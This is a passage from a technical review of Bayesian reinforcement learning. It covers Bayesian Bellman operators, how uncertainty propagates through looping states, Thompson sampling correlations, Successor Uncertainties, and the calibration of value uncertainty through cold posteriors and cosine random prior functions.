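The posterior then concentrates on $\phi^\star_\omega$, and the Bayesian Bellman operator converges to $\hat B_{\phi^\star_\omega}$. If the model can represent the true distribution of targets, this limit is the true Bellman operator applied to $\hat Q_\omega$. Otherwise, it is the model's closest approximation to it.

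The proof compares how well different parameters fit. The log of the posterior density is a sum of $N$ terms from the data and one from the prior, so when the sum is divided by $N$, the prior's contribution shrinks as $1/N$. The average fit approaches its expected value uniformly over all parameters. If some $\phi$ fits worse than the best one by 0.01 per observation, then after 1,000 observations its log density is about 10 lower, which makes it roughly 22,000 times less plausible.

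With a Gaussian model of targets, the best-fitting $\phi$ minimises the average squared distance between $\hat B_\phi$ and $T^\pi\hat Q_\omega$. This is a projection: it replaces $T^\pi\hat Q_\omega$ with the nearest function the model can represent. The error in step 5 therefore becomes the mean squared projected Bellman error, which earlier non-Bayesian algorithms already minimise. This error is zero at a temporal-difference fixed point, where applying the Bellman operator and then projecting leaves the Q-function unchanged.

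If the Q-function and the model are both linear in a list of features, the agent can solve step 5 in one calculation. The result is least-squares temporal-difference learning, a standard method, with the prior as a regulariser. In the paper's tests on nine policy-evaluation tasks, it had the lowest final error on six, but at least one existing least-squares method matched it to two decimal places on each of these. The theory predicts such similar errors, since the estimates differ mainly through the prior.

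The theorem gives some assurance about the average but little about uncertainty. A point estimate with no spread would also converge to $\phi^\star_\omega$, so consistency can't show that the posterior has the right width after 50 observations. The theorem also applies to only one fixed $\omega$ at a time. In the single-weight example, it correctly implies that the posterior concentrates on $1.8\omega$ for every $\omega$, but it doesn't give the agent a way to reach the solution at 0.

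### Where delayed target networks come from

For neural networks the exact posterior is intractable. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson approximate it with an ensemble based on randomised priors, as Osband and colleagues do. Each member $l$ fits its parameters to the targets while regularising them towards a random value $\varepsilon_l$ drawn from the prior. Let $\psi_l^\star(\omega_l)$ be the best-fitting parameters when the targets are computed with $\omega_l$. A solution for member $l$ is an $\omega_l$ that satisfies $\psi_l^\star(\omega_l) = \omega_l$.

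Finding the best fit anew for every candidate $\omega_l$ would take too long, so the algorithm updates two sets of weights at different speeds:

$$\psi_l \leftarrow \psi_l - \alpha\,\nabla_{\psi_l}(\text{fitting loss with targets from } \omega_l), \qquad \omega_l \leftarrow \omega_l + \beta(\psi_l - \omega_l).$$

The step size $\beta$ is much smaller than $\alpha$, so the weights $\psi_l$ have time to fit the current targets while $\omega_l$ follows slowly. If $\omega_l$ gives the always-paying machine a value of 4 and $\psi_l$ gives it 4.6, one update with $\beta = 0.01$ moves the slow value to 4.006. The slow weights are therefore a target network, meaning a delayed copy of the fast weights.

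Practitioners had introduced target networks to keep training stable. The older interpretation, in which the posterior is over Q-functions and does not depend on $\omega$, gives no reason for a second set of weights. If the uncertainty is about the Bellman operator, the second set is needed because the Q-function and the operator's output are different objects that are equal only at the solution. In the paper's continuous-control experiments, an agent without the separate slow weights failed where the full algorithm succeeded.

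By a second theorem, both sets of weights converge, even for a fixed data set, if the step sizes shrink suitably and the slow update has a locally stable solution. The last condition is a substantial assumption, because the slow update moves $\omega_l$ towards $\psi_l$ without accounting for how $\psi_l^\star$ will move in response. The paper criticises other methods for omitting the same kind of term. In the single-weight example, $\psi^\star(\omega) = 1.8\omega$, so the slow update pushes $\omega$ away from the solution at 0 until it reaches the edge of the permitted range. Because this solution is unstable, the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

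The paper suggests that a prior can provide the missing stability by pulling the weights towards fixed values. In this example, the prior would have to count for more than 0.8 observations for each one in the data, or over 800 after 1,000 steps. It would also have to get stronger with every new batch.

The two-speed algorithm still did well in practice. It converged on a three-state problem that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy designed to make temporal-difference learning diverge. The paper also compared versions of the algorithm on three tasks with neural networks: a pendulum with 20 links, a grid with puddles and a car climbing a hill. Across 24 data sets per task, the version with both separate slow weights and a prior had lower errors than versions with only one of these features. Runs took about 15 minutes, compared with 7 for ordinary temporal-difference learning. These tests used a single best-fitting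 $\phi$ instead of an ensemble, so they support the learning rule but not its uncertainty estimates.

### The two guarantees compared

Van der Vaart and colleagues describe the earlier work as proving convergence in the limit of infinite data. That describes the consistency theorem, but not the theorem about the two-speed algorithm. Set beside their own result for epistemic Bellman operators, the guarantees are:

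| | Consistency theorem | Two-speed theorem | Epistemic Bellman operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Grow without limit | Fixed | Fixed |
| Q-functions | Any that meet the smoothness conditions, including networks | The same | Tables |
| What converges | The posterior over the operator's output for one $\omega$ | The weights of each ensemble member | The belief about the whole table |
| Main condition | One best-fitting $\phi$ | A stable solution exists | The update is a contraction and the noise is independent of the Q-values |
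| Can the result depend on the start? | No | Yes | No |

The results concern different properties, so they don't conflict. The Bayesian Bellman operator becomes more accurate with more data. The contraction proof guarantees that repeated updates on the same data converge to one belief, but not that the belief is accurate, so it would hold even for ten misleading observations. In the tabular case, it also guarantees the stable solution that the two-speed theorem has to assume.

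### Words and substance

Van der Vaart and colleagues call a distribution over Q-values the "arguably more natural and direct" object. An agent chooses actions by their Q-values, so Thompson sampling must sample Q-values and an exploration bonus must measure their spread. A belief about the operator is useful to such an agent only if it is converted into a belief about Q-values.

Part of the dispute is about names. For the always-paying machine, both approaches compute the same bell curve for a given target value. In one approach it is called a posterior over the operator's output, and in the other a distribution over Q-values conditional on the target. Since the curve is the same, no experiment could favour either name. In both approaches, it isn't a posterior over Q-values given the data alone.

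The approaches differ in what they do about the target value. The exact construction in *Bayesian Bellman Operators* finds one $\omega$ and keeps the posterior at that point. An epistemic Bellman operator feeds the whole distribution back into the targets. After ten runs of the machine, the results are:

| Calculation | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's output at the solution $\omega = 5$ | 5 | 0.30 |
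| Fixed point of the epistemic Bellman operator | 5 | 0.52 |
| Bayes' rule, treating the value before and after a run as the same unknown | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The gap between the first two rows can be much larger when the uncertainty is about states further ahead. In the earlier example, a familiar step leads from state 1 to state 2, which the agent believes is worth 10, give or take 3. If $\omega$ is fixed so that state 2 has a value of 10, every target for state 1 is 9. The posterior over the operator's output at state 1 is then very narrow, although the Q-value of state 1 is still uncertain by 2.7. An agent that used the operator's spread as an exploration bonus would have no incentive to pass through state 1 to learn about state 2.

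*Bayesian Bellman Operators* says that its posterior avoids this problem, which is true of the ensemble but not of the exact posterior at a single $\omega$. Each ensemble member has its own $\omega_l$ and solves its own Bellman equation, so disagreement about state 2 carries back to state 1. For the machine with ten runs, the members' solutions are $5 + \varepsilon_l/2$, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If they all shared the target value 5, their fits would be $5 + \varepsilon_l/11$, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The algorithm that the paper recommends thus produces a distribution over Q-functions, much as van der Vaart and colleagues propose.

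The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.30 at that target value, rather than 0.09, so randomising the prior is not enough to reproduce it. The paper says the approximation is exact for linear Gaussian models, but this also requires adding random noise to the targets.

The choice of learning rule can also determine whether learning succeeds. With a table and a fixed policy, repeated updating and full-gradient descent reach the same mean, so the choice affects only speed and convenience. But repeated updating diverges with the single-weight network, while full-gradient descent finds the solution. An agent with shared parameters therefore has a reason to account for how its targets depend on $\omega$, whichever object it treats as uncertain.

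## Whether the computed spread is the right one: repeated states and correlated values

After ten runs of the always-paying machine, an epistemic Bellman operator gave a standard deviation of 0.52 and Bayes' rule gave 0.95. The prior kept both figures small. With a weaker prior the gap is much larger, because the operator's noise changes each round, whereas an owner who misjudges the machine's payment is wrong by the same amount every day.

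### A state that leads back to itself

Suppose the machine never breaks, but the owner doesn't know its mean daily payment $r$. The owner's belief about $r$ has variance $s^2$. Running the machine forever is worth $r/(1-\gamma)$, so the belief about its value has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The published equations give a different answer. The example below doesn't come from the papers themselves, but it uses only their formulas. In the uncertainty Bellman equation, with discounting added, the local uncertainty is $s^2$ and the next state is the same state, so $U = s^2 + \gamma^2 U$. An epistemic Bellman operator multiplies the old value by $\gamma$ and adds noise of variance $s^2$, which leads to the same equation. Both methods therefore give

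$$\frac{s^2}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

This variance is too small by a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$, which is 19 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 199 at $\gamma = 0.99$. O'Donoghue and colleagues derived their equation as an upper bound on the variance, but here its solution is below the true variance.

The error can change decisions. If the owner expects a payment of 1 and $s^2$ is 0.1, the value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2, but the recursions give a standard deviation of 0.73. If a buyer then offers 12, the probability that running the machine is better than selling it is 26% under the correct belief but 0.3% under the computed one. An agent that uses Thompson sampling with the computed belief would therefore almost never run the machine and learn its true value.

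The example breaks a stated assumption of each method. The uncertainty Bellman equation requires that the agent never visits a state twice in an episode. Van der Vaart and colleagues assume, for epistemic Bellman operators, that the noise is independent of the Q-values, but on the loop the error in the payment completely determines the error in the Q-value. Their convergence theorem still holds for the operator with independent noise, but that operator doesn't describe the owner's uncertainty.

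The correct equation for the variance contains one more term:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q) = s^2 + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q) + 2\gamma\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,Q).$$

Because $Q = r/(1-\gamma)$, the covariance of $r$ and $Q$ is $s^2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the three terms are $s^2$, $81s^2$ and $18s^2$, which sum to the correct $100s^2$. Omitting the covariance term removes only 18% of the total in one application of the recursion, but repeated applications reduce the variance to $5.3s^2$.

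The shortfall is smaller if the agent is less likely to return. Suppose the machine survives each day with a known probability, and only its mean payment is unknown. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the variances in units of $s^2$ are:

| Chance of surviving the day | Correct variance | Uncertainty Bellman equation | Epistemic Bellman operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 12.8 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
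| 1 | 100 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

The uncertainty Bellman equation is closer in the middle rows because it averages the variances of the next states. This overstates the variance, which offsets part of the error. The equation of Luis and colleagues, which is exact when states never repeat, removes this overstatement. With a survival chance of 0.8 and the variance of the payment included, their equation gives an impossible negative variance of about $-1.9s^2$. Replacing the negative contribution of the transitions with 0 raises the result to $2.8s^2$.

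### Fresh noise and persistent noise

An ensemble can give the correct variance for the loop if each member keeps one fixed perturbation of the data. Suppose one member always trains as if the machine paid 0.7 and another as if it paid 1.3. Their values settle at $0.7/(1-0.9) = 7$ and $1.3/(1-0.9) = 13$. If each member $i$ adds a fixed random number $z_i$ with variance $s^2$ to the payment, its value settles at $(\bar r + z_i)/(1-\gamma)$, where $\bar r$ is the estimated mean payment. The variance across members is then $s^2/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is the correct value.

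If each member instead draws a new perturbation every round, high and low draws partly cancel and the member's value keeps moving around 10. A single round adds the same variance in both cases, so they differ only in how long each perturbation lasts.

Bootstrapped DQN can have persistent noise of this kind when each network trains on its own fixed random subset of the data, because the network then learns from the same slightly unrepresentative rewards throughout training. Janz and colleagues note that if all the networks evaluate the same policy, the ensemble represents a belief over environments, one for each subset. In practice each network evaluates its own greedy policy, so the ensemble does not represent such a belief exactly.

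Sampling whole environments also keeps the noise persistent, because a sampled environment has the same transition probabilities every time the agent visits a state. Luis and colleagues compared this direct approach with the recursions in a grid of seven connected rooms, where an agent had 40 steps per episode and could return to earlier cells. The variance of the sampled Q-values was larger overall than the recursions' estimates, as the loop calculation would suggest. But the agent using this variance needed more episodes to reduce its uncertainty. The agent using Luis and colleagues' own equation lost the least reward, so good exploration is weak evidence that a computed variance is correct.

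### When to add variances and when to add standard deviations

On the loop, the correct standard deviation satisfies $\sigma = s + \gamma\sigma$, so here standard deviations obey a Bellman equation and variances don't. On the chain of ten small independent rewards, by contrast, adding variances gave the correct standard deviation of 0.1, and adding standard deviations gave 0.32. But if all ten rewards had the same unknown mean, an error in that mean would be repeated in all ten, and 0.32 would be correct.

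Most problems lie between these extremes. If the errors at any two steps have correlation $\rho$ and each has variance $s^2$, the variance of the discounted sum is

$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{s^2}{1-\gamma^2} + \rho\,\frac{s^2}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Over long horizons, even a slight correlation between errors matters. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a correlation of 0.01 triples the variance compared with independent errors. This particularly affects neural networks because they share weights between states.

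Recent methods still rely on independence. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) derives a recursion with the factor $\gamma^2$ for the uncertainty of all paths through a chosen state. The proof adds variances on the grounds that the "informational shocks" along a path are independent in a Markovian environment. The Markov property doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns only how the next state depends on the current state and action, while the agent's errors depend on what it has failed to learn. In the loop, for example, which is also Markovian, the errors are identical at every step.

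### Separate copies for each time step

O'Donoghue et al. and Luis et al. both note that a problem with a fixed number of steps can be freed of cycles by unrolling it, which means making a separate copy of each state for each time step.

If the machine runs for ten days, all ten copies of its state have the same unknown mean payment. No state repeats, but the beliefs about the copies are perfectly correlated, which violates the assumption that beliefs about different states are independent. To satisfy both assumptions, the agent has to treat each day's mean payment as a separate unknown.

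An agent can do this consistently if it also keeps the data for each day separate. Suppose daily payments have a standard deviation of 1, and the agent has watched ten episodes of ten days each. Without discounting, three calculations give:

| How the agent uses the 100 payments | Variance of the mean payment | Variance of the ten-day total |
|---|---|---|
| One unknown mean, all data pooled | 0.01 | $10^2 \times 0.01 = 1$ |
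| Ten unknown means, ten payments for each | 0.1 | $10 \times 0.1 = 1$ |
| All data pooled, errors treated as independent | 0.01 | $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ |

The calculation in the last row uses every payment as evidence about all ten days but treats the resulting errors as independent. This is the same mistake as on the loop, but over a finite number of days.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the consistent version. Its algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to each update, but the time step is part of the state, and the agent keeps a separate record of outcomes for each combination of time, state and action. This slows learning, because the agent can't use payments on day 1 to learn about day 2. For an infinite horizon, unrolling would also create infinitely many copies of each state, most of which the agent would never visit.

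### What a Bellman equation can compute when states repeat

Work from 2025 and 2026 does more to explain the difficulty with cycles than to remove it. The most general treatment, *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes static transition probabilities, which are unknown but fixed, from resampled ones, which are drawn independently at every step. An agent's uncertainty about a fixed environment is static, but a recursion with fresh noise describes the resampled case.

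Even the mean can depend on whether the unknown chance stays fixed or is redrawn at each step. The breakable machine whose daily survival chance was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9 had a mean value of 6 with that chance fixed. If the chance were redrawn each day, the mean would be 3.3, as in the mean model.

Benyamine and colleagues then ask which single-number summaries of a belief, such as the mean, a quantile or the worst case, obey a Bellman equation. They require the equation to hold for every finite problem in which beliefs about different states are independent and the set of possible environments has no gaps. They also assume that the summary depends only on the distribution of values and never falls when the value rises in every possible environment.

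Only the worst case and the best case qualify when the probabilities are static, while the mean also qualifies when they are resampled. The worst case qualifies because it is the same in both settings. If the machine's daily survival chance lies between 0.5 and 0.9, the worst environment has a chance of 0.5 every day, whether the chance is drawn once or redrawn each day.

Quantiles fail in both cases. Part of the proof shows that a suitable summary of a sum of independent quantities must equal the sum of their individual summaries. The 5% quantile of a standard normal variable is −1.645. For two independent ones, these quantiles add up to −3.29, but the 5% quantile of the variables' sum is −2.33.

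The theorem shows that cycles cause trouble for more than just variances, though it doesn't directly cover the uncertainty Bellman equation, because that equation calculates a variance using a separate mean. It also helps explain why researchers keep assuming fresh noise. Finding the policy with the best mean value is NP-hard when the probabilities are static, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist, but ordinary dynamic programming solves the problem when they are resampled.

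Benyamine and colleagues mention two ways around the result: enlarging the state, as the Bayes-adaptive approach does by adding the agent's belief, or applying the risk measure again at every step. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes the second, nested approach, with a risk measure over the posterior inside its Bellman equation.

The nested approach treats the uncertainty at each step as if it were the same uncertainty repeated. Suppose an agent uses the 16% quantile, which for a bell curve lies one standard deviation below the mean. For the looping machine, whose payment is 1 with a standard deviation of 0.32, the nested equation $V = 0.68 + 0.9V$ gives 6.8, which is correctly one standard deviation below the mean of 10. For the chain of ten independent rewards, however, the nested approach subtracts 0.32 from the total, although one standard deviation is only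 0.1. A cautious agent would therefore avoid long chains of small, unrelated uncertainties more than it should.

### Why correct variances are not enough

The noise also determines how the values of different states and actions vary together, which matters for an agent that explores by Thompson sampling. Janz and colleagues study this in a problem they call a binary tree. In each of $L$ successive states, one action moves the agent up to the next state and the other ends the episode. The only reward comes after $L$ moves up in a row. The action that moves the agent up varies at random from state to state, so the agent can't learn a general rule.

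They prove that an agent completes any given sequence of $L$ actions with probability at most $2^{-L}$ if its beliefs meet two conditions. The beliefs about different Q-values must be independent, and in each state the beliefs about all actions must be symmetric around the same number. The proof has three steps:

1. Consider the event that the required action has the highest sampled value in its state. Reflecting all sampled values around their common centre turns this into the event that the action has the lowest value. By symmetry, both events have the same probability.
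2. An action can't have both the highest and the lowest value when there is another action to compare it with. The two probabilities therefore add up to at most 1, and each is at most one half.
3. Because the values in different states are independent, the probability of choosing correctly $L$ times is at most the product of $L$ such probabilities.

For $L = 20$ the chance is below one in a million per episode, no better than choosing at random between two actions. The argument doesn't depend on the variances, so making them more accurate or larger doesn't help.

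A variation on the tree shows how ignoring correlations between values can hurt exploration. Suppose the agent knows everything except the reward at the top, and its belief about that reward is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without discounting, the value of moving up and continuing to the top equals this reward in every state, so each of these values also has a standard deviation of 1. An agent that samples the reward once per episode goes all the way up half the time and stops immediately the other half. An agent that samples each state's value separately from the same bell curve reaches the top of a ten-step tree in only one episode in 1,024, even though both agents have the correct mean and variance for every Q-value.

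O'Donoghue and colleagues' agent belongs to the second kind, because it draws separate noise for every action at every step. An epistemic Bellman operator with Gaussian noise has the same problem here if it evaluates the fixed policy of always moving up. In each round, the last state's value gets a new random draw, the state before it gets the draw from the previous round, and so on down the tree. At any moment the ten values therefore come from draws made in ten different rounds and are independent. The operator correlates two actions that lead to the same next state, but it loses the correlation between one step and the next. If the operator takes the maximum over actions instead, the beliefs are no longer symmetric and the theorem doesn't apply. Ensemble members with persistent noise keep the correlation between steps, since each member has one fixed estimate of the reward at the top.

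Janz and colleagues also prove that Thompson sampling does not require correct variances. The agent takes the action that ranks highest in the sampled table, so halving every value in every sampled table cuts the variances to a quarter without changing the agent's behavior. Errors on loops can still change the ranking, because the recursions understate the variance of a loop but not that of a chain of independent rewards. Agents that add an exploration bonus to each mean, however, depend on the variances themselves.

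Starting with very high value estimates could break the symmetry the proof relies on, because the estimates fall for actions the agent has tried. Janz and colleagues reply that this effect can disappear quickly in a neural network, where training on those actions also lowers the estimates for untried ones.

### How Successor Uncertainties restores the correlations

Successor Uncertainties, the method of Janz and colleagues, writes each Q-value as $\psi(s,a)^\top w$, where $\psi$ is the expected discounted sum of future features and only the reward weights $w$ are uncertain. If $w$ has covariance $\Sigma_w$, the covariance of any two Q-values is

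$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Q(s,a),\,Q(s',a')\big) = \psi(s,a)^\top\,\Sigma_w\,\psi(s',a').$$

At the start of an episode, the agent draws one $w$ and uses it in every state, so all its sampled values depend on the same guess about the rewards.

This also gives the correct variances for the loop. With a single feature equal to 1, $\psi$ for the looping machine is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$, so the variance is $10^2 s^2$. With a known survival chance of 0.8, $\psi$ is 3.57 and the variance is $12.8s^2$.

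A three-step tree shows how the correlations affect exploration. Suppose the rewards of all six actions are unknown and independent, each with variance 1, there is no discounting, and $\psi$ describes a policy that picks both actions equally often. The value of moving up in the first state includes half the value of each action in the second state. Its covariance is 0.75 with the value of moving up in the second state and 0.5 with the value of stopping there. In sampled tables where moving up has the higher value in the first state, it therefore also has the higher value in the second about 53% of the time.

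The effect is small at first but grows as the agent learns. Once it knows the rewards in the first two states, all its remaining uncertainty comes from the third, and a sampled table that favours moving up in the first state always favours it in the second. Janz and colleagues prove a related result for longer trees. If the agent has explored at random so far and has fully learned $\psi$, after enough visits it is more likely than not to keep going up, towards the furthest state it has seen.

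In the binary tree experiments, the agent using the uncertainty Bellman equation did no better than random exploration, as the theorem predicts. Successor Uncertainties and Bootstrapped DQN both solved large trees, but Bootstrapped DQN needed about 25 times as much computation for similar performance.

Because the method leaves out uncertainty about transitions, it would give a variance of 0, instead of the correct 10.3, for the owner who knows the daily payment but thinks the survival chance is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1. The method also evaluates a single policy, the average of those that Thompson sampling would follow, although each sampled table would lead to its own policy.

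With neural networks, the agent learns the features together with $\psi$ and the rewards. Because the features keep changing, the regression gradually reduces the weight of old data. An additional loss trains the Q-values directly, which improved performance in practice.

Correlations can also help for the wrong reason. An agent with Bayesian regression on the last layer failed on the binary tree, although earlier studies had found that such agents easily solve similar problems. In those problems, the same action meant "up" in every state. If the network has $d$ always-positive features, a sampled set of weights favours that action on all of them with probability $2^{-d}$, however long the path is. With a single feature, the agent reaches the reward in at least half of its episodes while ignoring which state it is in.

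## Whether learned value uncertainty is calibrated

One can work out the correct spread by hand for a loop or a small tree, but nobody can compute the correct posterior for a neural network trained on millions of transitions. Researchers instead compare the network's predicted uncertainty with its actual errors. The uncertainty is calibrated if the two agree, so that 90% intervals contain the true Q-value about 90% of the time.

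### Testing a Q-value whose true value is unknown

Researchers can estimate the true Q-value with a simulator. They freeze the policy, set the simulator to a chosen state, take the chosen action, and then follow the policy for a long time, adding up the discounted rewards. The average over several rollouts is the reference value. Cutting off the rollouts barely changes the estimate, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to less than 0.005% of its original value.

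Random variation in the returns is a bigger problem. For the machine that survives each day with probability 0.8, single returns have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so the average of 16 rollouts is typically off by about 0.54. An agent with an exactly correct value estimate and no reported uncertainty would therefore look overconfident in this test. Reducing the typical error of the average to 0.1 would take about 470 rollouts.

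Given reference values for many states, there are three common measures:

- Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the reference value.
- The correlation between the stated standard deviation and the absolute error shows whether larger errors come with larger stated uncertainty.
- The detection score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar state has a higher stated uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

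Only coverage depends on the scale of the uncertainty. Suppose an agent's errors are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 3 in three equally large groups of states, and the agent reports these values. Its 90% intervals then contain the true value 90% of the time. If it divides all its reported standard deviations by ten, the correlation and the detection score stay the same, but the 90% intervals contain the true value only 13% of the time.

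In this example the correlation is only about 0.45 even for the calibrated agent, because a single error can be small by chance where the uncertainty is large. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that the uncertainty estimates are bad. Coverage can also mislead, since an agent could reach 90% on average by using one wide interval for every state, which would not help distinguish good value estimates from bad ones.

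Testing many states of one agent also gives less evidence than it seems to. In the ten-step tree where only the reward at the top is unknown, the ten values of moving up share the same error, so the ten intervals either all contain the true values or all miss them. Measuring coverage reliably requires many independently trained agents.

### The assumption that sets the scale

Many Bayesian Q-learning methods assume that temporal-difference errors are Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$ chosen by the designer. With a weak prior and $n$ observations of an action, the posterior for a given target has a standard deviation of about $\sigma/\sqrt n$. If the true noise is four times as large as the assumed $\sigma$, every interval is four times too narrow, and the 90% intervals contain the true value only 32% of the time.

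van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, tested whether the errors are Gaussian at all. There are good reasons to doubt it. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy, a fully trained agent has no temporal-difference errors. Dearden and colleagues had justified the bell curve by noting that a return is a sum of many rewards, but this argument is weak when episodes are short or most rewards are zero. Even if the values of two successive states both followed bell curves, their difference need not, because the two values depend on the same future rewards.

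The researchers trained ordinary Q-learning agents on 18 small benchmark environments for 50 million steps each. They collected 8,192 temporal-difference errors per test, rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and applied a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A simulation of 10,000 samples from the assumed distribution supplied the threshold for rejection. The test rejected both the normal distribution and the logistic distribution, a proposed alternative, in every environment. (The appendix names the Laplace distribution instead of the logistic. It also puts the threshold at the 0.05th percentile of the simulated gaps, where a 5% test needs the 95th. If that is more than a misprint, the test rejected too easily.)

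With so many errors, a gap of about 0.01 is enough to reject a distribution, so rejection alone doesn't show that the Gaussian is a poor approximation. The shapes of the error distributions are better evidence. In a simplified version of the game Breakout, the errors had a much sharper peak than the Gaussian with which the Bayesian agent performed best. The shapes differed widely between environments even after rescaling, and within one environment they changed during training. An agent would therefore need a different likelihood for each task, and possibly for each stage of learning.

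### Sharpened posteriors and better priors

If the prior and the likelihood are right, acting on the posterior should be hard to improve on. To test this, van der Vaart and colleagues raised the posterior to a power,

$$p(\theta\mid D)^{1/T},$$

where $T$ is called the temperature. For a bell curve, this multiplies the variance by $T$, so $T = 0.01$ shrinks the standard deviation to a tenth. At $T = 0$ only the most probable weights remain. When a temperature below 1 works better, researchers speak of a cold posterior effect, which is already known from image classification.

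The agent ran ten Markov chains in parallel to sample network weights and explored by Thompson sampling. The researchers used 90 trials to tune the settings on Breakout at $T = 1$, then changed only the temperature. Lower temperatures gave higher scores in four simplified Atari games, including Breakout, over 50 random seeds per game. On the Deep Sea grid, an ensemble at $T = 0$ also solved the task more often than the full posterior, over 40 seeds and 200,000 episodes per run.

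This suggests that something in the model is wrong, but it doesn't measure calibration. Scores also depend on how well a sampled network plays, so noise in the weights can lower an agent's score even if its uncertainty is correct. Setting $T = 0$ doesn't remove all uncertainty from the ensemble either, because training from different random weights can end in different solutions.

The prior causes part of the problem. The usual Gaussian prior assigns almost no probability to very large weights, but they were fairly common in networks trained on the benchmarks. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted the trained weights much better. Under a Gaussian, about 0.006% of weights lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.35% under a Laplace distribution.

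Replacing the Gaussian prior with a Laplace prior of the same standard deviation raised scores at $T = 1$ over 30 seeds, without new tuning. A learned prior raised them further, nearly closing the gap between $T = 1$ and $T = 0$ in three of the four games. It modelled each layer's weights with an 11-parameter distribution fitted to networks from other environments. Neither prior made much difference at $T = 0$, which suggests that they improved the posterior's spread more than its centre.

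Correcting the likelihood was less successful. The researchers fitted a distribution to the errors of a trained agent in each game, then used it as the likelihood for a new agent that also had the learned prior. The new agent learned nothing in Asterix. In the other three games, $T = 1$ now beat $T = 0$, but agents at both temperatures scored far below those that had only the learned prior. In Breakout, the best agents with a Gaussian likelihood scored several times as high as those with the fitted likelihood.

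The likelihood also serves as the training loss, which may explain this failure. A sharply peaked distribution that fits the small errors of a trained agent produces very large gradients on the large errors early in training, so a statistically accurate likelihood can still make a network hard to train. The paper concludes that likelihoods near the true distribution close the cold posterior gap. They did so in three games, but with much lower performance.

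In the dissertation that includes this study, van der Vaart acknowledges that most of the experiments measured performance rather than the quality of the posterior, which is very hard to assess for networks with many weights. Van der Vaart suggests that Bayesian methods may suit models of the environment better, because there the process that generates the transitions is itself a valid likelihood.

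### Confidence between clusters of data

Even if an agent's uncertainty estimates are not correctly scaled, they should be high where it has no data. Diaz-Bone and colleagues first tested this on ordinary regression, which has no bootstrapped targets to interfere. They drew a smooth random function on the interval from 0 to 10 and placed 150 training points in three tight clusters. A ten-member ensemble had low uncertainty between the clusters, although its predictions there were wrong. Adding the usual randomised prior functions did not fix this.

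This happens because these functions come from random networks whose outputs are almost straight lines over this interval. The simplest way for the trained part of a member to cancel a straight line in two clusters of data is to learn the opposite line, which also cancels it between them. The members then agree in the gap, although they were not trained on any data there.

The proposed replacement is a sum of $m$ cosine waves with random frequencies and phases:

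$$g(x,z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}}\sum_{i=1}^m \cos(\omega_{z,i}^\top x + b_{z,i}).$$

Here $z$ indexes the ensemble member, and $\omega_{z,i}$ and $b_{z,i}$ are the random frequencies and phases. The designer chooses a length scale $\ell$, which controls how fast the prior function varies. Its values at two points a distance $\ell$ apart have a correlation of 0.61, and at $3\ell$ the correlation is 0.01. Data in one cluster therefore reveal little about the prior function far away, so the uncertainty remains in the gaps between clusters.

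The researchers also used eight standard regression data sets. For each of ten splits, they sorted the points along one input, removed the middle third from training and treated it as unfamiliar. The detection score counted only those unfamiliar points where the prediction was clearly wrong, with an error above the 90th percentile of errors on familiar points. These are the average results, with the synthetic task for comparison:

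| Model | Detection, eight data sets | Correlation with error, eight data sets | Detection, synthetic task | Correlation with error, synthetic task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble on resampled data | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Neural-network prior functions | 0.75 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| Cosine prior functions, $\ell = 0.25$ | 0.84 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Cosine prior functions, $\ell = 0.5$ | 0.80 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

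On the eight data sets, the cosine functions were best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but the plain ensemble was best at ranking errors. This may be because the models with prior functions learned their uncertainty from the inputs alone, so it could reflect missing data but not labels that were noisy or hard to fit. The true function was also unknown for these data sets, so the errors were measured against a network trained on all the data, and that network may be wrong.

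The scale of the uncertainty is a separate problem. Making every prior function ten times as large would make the disagreement in unfamiliar regions about ten times as large, but would hardly change predictions at the training points. The designer therefore can't use the training data to determine how large the prior functions should be.

### How random prior functions disturb value learning

Values bring an additional difficulty, because the prior function appears at both ends of a temporal difference. If the Q-function is $f + g$, where $f$ is trained and $g$ is fixed, then

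$$r + \gamma(f+g)(s',a') - (f+g)(s,a) = \tilde r + \gamma f(s',a') - f(s,a),$$

$$\tilde r = r + \gamma g(s',a') - g(s,a).$$

The trained network therefore learns values in the ordinary way, but from the reward $\tilde r$ instead of $r$. Suppose every real reward is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and a member's prior function takes the values 2, −1 and 3 in three successive states. The first two altered rewards are then −1.9 and 4.7.

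This does no harm in a table with complete data, because the added terms cancel along a path and sum to $-g$ at the starting state, so $f$ learns $Q - g$ and the total $f + g$ is correct. But a neural network only approximates these values, and its errors enter later targets. Diaz-Bone and colleagues find that this destabilises learning, especially when the prior functions vary quickly.

Their remedy divides the Q-function into four parts, $Q = b + c + g + h$, and trains three of them separately:

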